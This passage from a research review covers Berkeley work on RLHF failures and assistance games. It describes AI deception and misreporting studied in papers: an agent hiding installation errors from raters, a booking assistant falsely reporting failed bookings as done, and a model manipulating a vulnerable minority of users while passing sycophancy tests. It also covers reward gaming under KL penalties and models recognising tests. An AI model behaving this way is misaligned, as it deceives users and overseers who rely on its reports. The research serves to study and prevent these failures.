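An AI assistant may browse the web, run commands and call other programs while the user sees only a short report. A rater who sees only that report has an observation $o$ and must guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief $B(s \mid o)$ and assume that ratings follow the expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF on these ratings trains the model to maximise how good its behaviour looks, $G_{\text{obs}}$, when the developer wanted it to maximise how good its behaviour is, $G$.

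Their simplest example is an agent that installs software. It has installed a driver, worth 1 to the user, and can now stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log, which is all that raters see. Suppose a concealed failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because people dislike concealment. Suppose also that the installation works half the time, and that raters who find no mention of CUDA in the log think the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure.

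A concealed failure is then worth $1 - 6 = -5$. Raters see a log that could also mean the agent stopped, which is worth $1$, so they value the log at the average of the two, $-2$. An open failure is worth $-4$, and raters value it correctly.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True expected value | Expected value to raters |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | -2 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
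| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. With these rewards, hiding errors scores higher unless raters believe the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on simulated ratings for this example, varying the raters' suspicion and the penalty for concealment. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

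They call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy exhibits it if raters overestimate that policy more on average than they do the truly best policy, and also score it higher. Here the average overestimate is 1.5, since an outcome worth $-5$ looks like $-2$ half the time, and the best policy has none. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

The other failure, overjustification, can occur when raters are too suspicious. A policy exhibits it if the policy achieves less than the best policy but raters underestimate it less. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and raters are 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is the best choice, worth 1, but raters value it at $-4.4$. Trying the installation in full view is worth $-2.5$, and raters value it correctly because they can see the result, so RLHF selects it even though it will probably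 fail. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. If RLHF then selects a suboptimal policy over the truly optimal one, the selected policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

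An obvious fix is to tell the learning algorithm what raters can see and what they tend to conclude from it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case worked through in the table. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two outcomes' rewards from the ratings. It can assign an enormous reward to success with errors suppressed, lower the other reward to match, and still fit every rating perfectly, however much data it has.

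The theory assumes that raters calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, which nobody does when reading a log of several thousand lines. The proposed fix also assumes that the learner knows the raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues defend their model of the rater as optimistic, since they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their simulations had only a handful of states and no language model. The researchers show that hiding errors can be the correct solution to the problem the developer set, but experiments are needed to find out how often real training runs arrive at it.

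### Users who reward the wrong thing

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on whether a system that maximises approval will learn to manipulate the people who give it. Researchers had already studied this question in recommender systems, which learn from clicks. Chatbot companies also collect free feedback from users, as thumbs up or down, and may be tempted to train on it.

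Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated a simple loop. The model talks to simulated users, the users give a thumbs up or down, and a training method designed for such feedback makes the approved replies more likely. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

- users tell a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit they want to indulge, and approve of encouragement;
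- users ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that they can't see;
- users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, and those who do so enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly;
- users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habit, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. These false claims are deceptive inflation in an actual language model, since the user rates the assistant's report without being able to see the error. Training had the same effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters.

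Not every user of a therapy chatbot wants encouragement, so the researchers made most users respond well to honest advice and only a small minority respond well to harmful advice. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The details implied, for instance, that the person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without such an obvious clue. This happens because a model gets more approval by making an exception for these users than by treating everyone well.

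That makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference at all. A developer who looked only at average scores would have had no reason to withhold the model.

The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into every round, up to three quarters of the data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that looked harmful before the main model trained on them. This worked better, but in the booking conversations the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of the trip, a subtler tactic that also earned approval.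 For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

When the researchers let a trained therapy model write down its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

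The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that their set-up for advice about harmful actions is unrealistic. They also could not get training to work well over longer conversations, so the results come from exchanges of one or two turns. Paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The 2% result is still the most useful one, because it assumes only that a few users in a hundred reward bad advice and that something in what they write identifies them.

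In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) worked on the reward model instead of the data. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and lowered the reward for replies where the probe found them. Optimising against the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. The method requires a developer to know in advance which fault to look for.

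### Preferences that the system changes

In the therapy conversations, it is fairly clear that the users' approval is a poor guide to their interests. Things are harder when the approval is sincere and the machine helped to bring it about. The original assistance game leaves this out, since a person's $\theta$ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it move. In their model the machine's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next $\theta$, according to a rule

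$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods.

The designer has to decide whether to use the person's present judgement or that of an earlier or later version of them. In one example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would never want this, and the first exposure is worth $-100$ to him. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each further exposure at $+100$.

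A designer might add up how Bob feels at each moment, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Three exposures then score $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at the time.

The designer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. This protects him if he starts out as his ordinary self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and prevent him from changing back. The researchers call this reward lock-in. On one interpretation, reward modelling has the same structure, because developers first learn a reward model from people's present judgements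 and then train against it. Someone who currently endorses an unhealthy way of thinking could get a therapy chatbot that reinforces it, even if they would eventually have questioned it on their own.

Making the system short-sighted only partly helps. A system that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from changing a person to get more reward later, but shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found none satisfactory. Each either risked influencing people in ways they would object to or was so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action was to do nothing.

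The formal description can't settle whether Bob's original preferences or his changed ones should count, even if the original ones seem to be the real ones. The same mathematics could describe a machine persuading a reluctant person to take up something that they will later be glad of, and most people would judge that influence differently. This may be the most serious problem in these studies for the assistance game, because uncertainty about $\theta$ is little use to a machine if nobody can say which $\theta$ it should be trying to learn.

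The examples are simplified, and the conflict in Bob's case depends on numbers that the researchers chose. Carroll and colleagues are less pessimistic than their result suggests. Even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways that others find acceptable, and the researchers hope that machines could reach similar compromises.

### Raters who disagree

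Different people's preferences conflict, and developers usually fit one reward model to many people's ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the resulting score represents. Hadfield-Menell had led the original work on assistance games, in which the machine serves one person. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following.

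They proved that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. It therefore measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government subsidy for poorer students. The information is worth −1 to each of them, because it wastes their time, and 20 to each of the other users. Its average value is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

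Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 51 raters out of 100 rank three answers A, B, C, in that order, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But every rater prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is about 75%, against 51% for A, and the reward model puts B first. If C had not been in the data, A would have won. Raters who understand this have a reason to lie about how they rank C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover what people want on average, even with a better algorithm.

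Their partial remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters were judging by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to prompts written to elicit harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

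| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of rating produced a model that scored the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time, because a harmful reply is often a very helpful one. Judging each reply by the low end of its range of scores roughly halved that rate, with a small loss in helpfulness. Without this cautious rule, the same model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The work is also a modest contribution to adversarial robustness, the study of how well systems hold up against people who try to make them misbehave. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured reward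 models in this test, and a chatbot trained against one might behave differently.

If RLHF is already a voting rule, developers who use it are choosing a voting rule, even if unintentionally. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and others, argues that they should choose deliberately. Social choice theory is the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The paper applies it to who should give feedback, what they should be asked for, and how developers should combine the answers. A company that replaces individual ratings with a written set of principles still faces these questions, because somebody has to decide whose principles to include.

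The paper helped open a line of research, though it offers no new training method and social choice theory proves that no voting rule has every property one would want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that uses the theory's axioms to identify where particular alignment methods provably fail, and warns that classical voting theory omits distinctive features of the problem. Russell lists a theory for many people at once among the things assistance games lack, and this line of research is the closest the Berkeley work on RLHF comes to supplying one.

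### Staying close to a base model

Developers know that their reward models are faulty. Their usual protection is to penalise the trained model for drifting away from the base model it started as. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to an answer $y$. It is the average amount of evidence that one answer from the trained model provides that it did not come from the base model. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence, the best possible result is

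$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a belief update, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. It also points out that without the penalty, the model collapses into repeating whatever scores best.

Under this formula, the method's safety depends on which answers the base model gives zero probability. Suppose the base model gives an answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the trained model gives it 96% of the time. An answer with probability zero under the base model would stay at zero.

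Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that penalizing a trained model for departing from its base model rules out too little. A base model predicts what people would write, and a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to many things that people would never do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but a base model that imitates them presses it 1% of the time because it can't be sure. A trained model that also presses it 1% of the time receives no penalty, even though the person would never press it.

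Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. Any hypothesis about how people behave has a rival that agrees with it about everything up to now, but adds that after some event that has never yet occurred, people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. An ideal predictor halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to state it, so if the addition takes 20 bits, the rival has about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, which adds about 20 bits of divergence once and little afterwards.

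More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they had the open model Mixtral write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side to make the student's replies sound positive, with a fixed limit on the total divergence over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and always earns half marks. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little. A limit of 10 nats partly produced the same behavior. Ten nats corresponds to the factor of 22,000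 above, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would meet a student's remarks with repeated silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

The experiment supports part of the argument, because training settled on a simple behaviour that the base model had failed to rule out, and the penalty did not prevent it. The theorem's more alarming step is that the simple behaviour will be near-perfect reward maximisation, which for a very capable agent could mean taking control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested that step, and the behaviour they observed, a sulking teacher, is far from demonstrating it. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Real language models may not hedge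 in the same way, although the experiment is some evidence that they do.

Their proposed fix resembles the assistance game. The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. The method remains theoretical because nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model.

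### How much of the old framework carried over

Lang and colleagues' work is the clearest case of recasting the older theory. They kept its reward function and its noisily rational human, changed only what the human could see, and derived results about a method that companies were using. Carroll and colleagues did something similar when they let $\theta$ change. The other studies draw less on the older theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem comes from voting theory and Cohen and colleagues' from the mathematics of program length, and neither involves a game between a person and a machine. Williams and colleagues' paper is mostly experimental, and researchers with no interest in assistance games could have written it. Like the older work, all of these studies rest on the assumption that human feedback is flawed evidence about what people want, so a machine that takes it at face value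 will go wrong.

Russell's part in these studies is consistent with his view that standard training is a mistake, since the papers he co-wrote describe what is wrong with it. CHAI also kept working on its other subjects. Its news page lists the papers on sycophancy and social choice alongside work on agents that learn when to ask an expert for help.

The models in these experiments are now old, and most were small even at the time, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Whether the mechanisms still matter depends on how developers train today. Cohen and colleagues criticise a penalised objective that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) still presents as standard. A different algorithm would not necessarily help. Lang and colleagues' analysis extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate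 reward model, and Williams and colleagues saw similar manipulation in early tests with a different training method.

Changing where the feedback comes from would matter more. An AI judge could read a whole log that no human rater would finish, which should make hidden errors less of a problem, though the judge in the booking experiment still missed the subtler manipulation. If developers reward code for passing automatic tests, the model has no rater to flatter. But a test checks only part of what a program does, so an agent's failures can still go undetected, as they did when the agent kept errors out of the log.

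## Berkeley's continued work on assistance games and provable safety

While some CHAI researchers studied RLHF, others continued the centre's pre-GPT-3 programme. Russell and his staff list five research areas in the centre's May 2023 progress report: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and the social effects of AI. Language models are not among them. Only one of the few dozen papers they list for the previous year has "language models" in its title, though most of that work must have started before ChatGPT came out.

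Russell and his staff mention language models mainly as a reason to want provable safety. They argue that nobody designs a language model in the traditional sense, because training produces a network that works on unknown principles. Good performance to date is therefore little assurance about the next unusual situation. As an example, they cite CHAI researchers' wins against programs that play the board game Go better than any person. The researchers used a silly strategy that no human opponent would fall for. Their wins show that a network can be superhuman in ordinary play and still have a weakness that nobody has noticed. Whether anyone could have proved that no such weakness existed is a harder question, and most of the work in this section addresses some part of it.

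### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games had a poor record in practice. In earlier experiments, the person being assisted had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero*, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

The game takes place in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house inside a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The assistant sees the grid and the person's actions, but not the blueprint, which corresponds to $\theta$. On each turn, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward of +1 for each block placed or broken that brings the grid closer to the blueprint, and -1 for each one that takes it further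 away. They can't talk, so the assistant must infer the blueprint from the person's actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant alongside a fixed simulated human, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if good results followed it. The assistant learned to do nothing. Placing a block that has probability $p$ of being right gains $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so the assistant should build only when it is more than 50% sure. At the start of training it is nearly always wrong, so the clearest signal it gets is that building loses points. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes the results of the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the blueprint is sometimes wrong.

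Changing the reward helped a little. One change rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither the reward for its actions nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a network to predict both. From the history $h$ of the game so far, the network estimates which block the blueprint has in each cell, what the person will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward is still to come. Training then repeats a cycle:

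1. In simulation, the assistant tries a promising action, draws the person's action from its predictions, and works out the resulting grid.
2. It estimates the reward for that step by averaging over the possible blueprints,
$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$
where $h'$ is the history including the new step.
3. It repeats this many times, building up a tree of possible futures, and favours the action that the search came back to most often.
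4. After a batch of games, training moves the predictions of blueprints and human actions towards the real ones, the suggested actions towards the ones the search chose, and the estimates of future reward towards the reward that followed.

The assistant can sum over $10^{400}$ blueprints only because the network treats each cell separately, so it needs just ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. This gives the assistant an explicit belief about what the person wants, of a kind that language models lack. The method depends on being able to divide a house into cells and treat them separately, and it isn't obvious that what people want from an assistant in general can be divided this way.

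The researchers tested each assistant with the simulated human over 1,000 games, on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best changes to its training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

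The search matters for training, but AssistanceZero did equally well in these tests when the researchers turned the search off and let the network choose actions directly. Memory matters both during and after training. A version that saw only the current grid built nothing useful, presumably because much of the evidence about the blueprint is in the order of the person's actions.

All of this depends on a good simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two maximised reward, one of them with some randomness, as in the formulas of the 2010s. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that copied 18 recorded games by five people predicted individual moves much better, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The best approach combined the two, searching for rewarding actions while staying close to the copied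 behaviour. It built 26% of the house in three minutes and 75% in ten, compared with 25% and 80% for people. The theory had originally assumed nearly rational people, but assistants trained with the reward-maximising humans were the least helpful when the researchers paired them with other human models.

The researchers also trained Minecraft assistants using versions of the methods companies use. They trained one network to predict the person's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. It built 2.3% of the house, and 2.9% after further training to imitate an expert human helper. AssistanceZero built 26% in the same test. The imitator had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also leaves out RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues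 explain that RLHF raters normally compare single replies, and that nobody can sensibly judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then in varying order alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks, though nobody had programmed it to do so. A machine that treats human actions as evidence about $\theta$ should respond this way, and the study is good evidence that the idea works outside toy problems.

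### The recipe for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how the same approach could replace RLHF in post-training. A developer would collect many task descriptions in ordinary language, each serving as a $\theta$. A language model would play a user with one of these tasks in mind and exchange messages with the assistant until the user ended the conversation. Another language model, shown the task description, would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code has to pass, some of them hidden from the user.

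An assistant trained like this has a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive. If it persuades the user that a broken program works, it still fails the hidden tests. However, this protection depends on what the judge can see. A judge who reads only the conversation can't see a failed booking either, so the problem of raters who see only part of the work returns.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an assistant trained by this exact method, but other researchers use most of its parts. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar assistant, trained by reinforcement learning over conversations of several turns with a simulated user, whose intent a larger language model had written. Every version trained this way did better than the model it started from. The main difference is the reward, which the assistant received on every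 turn, based on either a judge's reading of the conversation so far or the simulated user's opinion of the reply. The second option again rewards approval, which Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists two earlier systems, SWEET-RL and UserRL, that also train agents against simulated users. This kind of training is spreading, but mostly without drawing on the theory of assistance games.

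The simulated user is a weak point here too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that a model trained to be a perfect assistant makes an unrealistic user. It is cooperative and well organised, and it rarely ends a conversation, which is a problem when the method relies on the user to decide when to stop. The paper proposes training models on the user's side of real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulated person affects the assistant's ability to work with real people, a question Laidlaw and colleagues had studied in Minecraft. It notes that most researchers still just ask a language model to act as the user.

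Anca Dragan, one of the senior researchers behind AssistanceZero, has also worked on an approach that leaves out the hidden goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Evan Ellis, Dragan and others, trains a programming assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. The assistant learns when to write code and when to leave an important decision to the programmer, using existing text and no human ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This approach is appealing because an assistant can make someone better able to pursue a goal without working out what the goal is.

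Assistance games remain a small research field. The *Assistance games, assistive agents* entry in Shallow Review, a catalogue of safety research, lists five recent papers, and Dragan or Russell co-wrote four of them.

### What an efficient assistant can guarantee

AssistanceZero works in one game, but its designers cannot prove that it would work in another. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods for a repeated assistance game that come with such a proof. All five authors, including Russell, are at Berkeley.

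The game has $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a preference $\theta^{(t)}$, which may differ from the previous one, and takes an action. The assistant sees that action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see and receive the same reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The person and the assistant start with no common language, so they have to learn what the person's actions mean while also earning reward.

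A fixed way of playing consists of a rule $\pi_H$ that tells the person what to do for each preference and a rule $\pi_A$ that tells the assistant how to respond to each action. Assistance regret measures how far the pair fall short of the best such rules, chosen with hindsight:

$$R^\alpha_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

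The second sum is what they earned with the rules they were using at the time. The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best rules' reward that they have to match, so $\alpha = 1$ requires all of it and $\alpha = 0.5$ requires half. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve this for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$ (about 0.63), so in the long run the person and the assistant earn at least 63% of the best possible average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, or like $T^{1/2}$ if the two have agreed on a code beforehand. Cutting the shortfall per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second.

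The figure of 63% arises because it is hard to choose what the assistant should be able to do on request. Suppose the person has two buttons and six possible wishes, and the assistant must assign one response to each button. Response A satisfies wishes 1 to 4, B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Taking the most useful response first means choosing A and then either B or C, which covers five wishes. The best choice is B and C, which covers all six. With three responses anyone can check every combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 20 wishes, five buttons and ten responses, there are about $10^{19}$ pairs of rules.

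Two observations make the general problem manageable. First, once the assistant's responses are fixed, the person can pick the action that gets the best result, so only the assistant's rule needs optimising. Second, each extra response adds less value when more responses are already available, because those responses already satisfy more of the same wishes. Problems with this property, called submodularity, have efficient methods that always reach at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum.

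The proof that no efficient method can do better runs the button example in reverse. In the maximum coverage problem, one has a collection of sets and must choose $k$ of them that together contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem can be turned into an assistance game:

- each element becomes a preference;
- each set becomes a response, worth 1 if it contains the element and 0 otherwise;
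- the person gets $k$ actions, which serve only as signals.

The best pair of rules then earns exactly the share of elements that the best $k$ sets cover. The computer scientist Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than slightly over 63%. An assistant that quickly learned to earn more than 63% of the optimum could be used to tell them apart. Since the learner may use random numbers, no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in the class NP, which very few computer scientists believe. The result concerns the worst case, though, and ordinary games may well be easier.

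The two players also have to coordinate without a common controller. In the proposed method, the person works out a good pair of rules and rarely changes them, while the assistant adapts quickly when they change. The faster rate requires a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into complete rules for the assistant, so the person can announce a change instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it.

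This model differs greatly from a deployed chatbot. The guarantee holds only if the person also runs a fairly elaborate algorithm, which no user will do. The assistant receives the true reward after every round, whereas a chatbot receives a thumbs up at best. The computing time grows with the number of possible preferences, which rules out the Minecraft game, let alone everything people ask of a chatbot. Each round consists of one action and one response, and the researchers leave longer interactions about a single preference to future work. Language helps with one part, because people and chatbots already share a code. An instruction such as "from now on, answer in French" does roughly what the codebook does.

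The preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing how the players had behaved, no learning method would be safe. With three preferences and two signals, such an opponent could keep the players' score at least a sixth of a point per round below that of the best fixed rules, however long they played. Real preferences don't come from an opponent, but the guarantee also doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want, the case that worried Carroll and colleagues.

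### Proofs about the outside world

CHAI has also supported a broader approach, verifying an AI system's effects whatever its objective. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, it held a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI, its first with government funding. The 51 attendees met to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that people can verify. They included specialists in control theory, safety engineering and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

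Russell later joined 16 co-authors, most of them from other institutions, in a more developed proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It calls for developers to provide a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the model is right. For an insulin pump run by AI, the model would describe how the patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification might require that blood sugar stay above a dangerously low level. The guarantee could be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

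Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A system might even recognise that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

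The main objection is that the difficulty has only moved. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, makes the point that a proof about a model is useful only to someone already convinced that the model matches reality. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong}).$$

If the verifier proves that harm has a probability of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the guarantee only limits the risk to about 5%. The speaker would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by two *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* co-authors that DNA synthesis machines should have to produce a proof that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does,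 so nobody could write the model needed for that proof. He adds that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools.

Defenders of provable safety made two replies in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One is that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday matter, which doesn't help much, because knowing the laws that govern particles doesn't give anyone a usable model of a living cell. The better reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they happen to have. A limit on how much insulin a pump can release in an hour requires almost no biology, and the pump's designers can prove that it respects the limit. But such guarantees are narrow, and they suit a pump much better than a general assistant, whose possible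 effects include anything that words can bring about.

The specification has the same weakness as the model. A rule that a system must never cause harm needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and philosophers have long disagreed about both. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and suggest using several specifications at once or a range of specifications that a system has learned. But learning a specification is a form of value learning, so the proof would assume that the hardest part had been done correctly. Carey had raised a similar objection to the off-switch theorem. The problem will probably persist for general-purpose systems, though many proofs about parts of them remain possible.

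### Agents that ask for help

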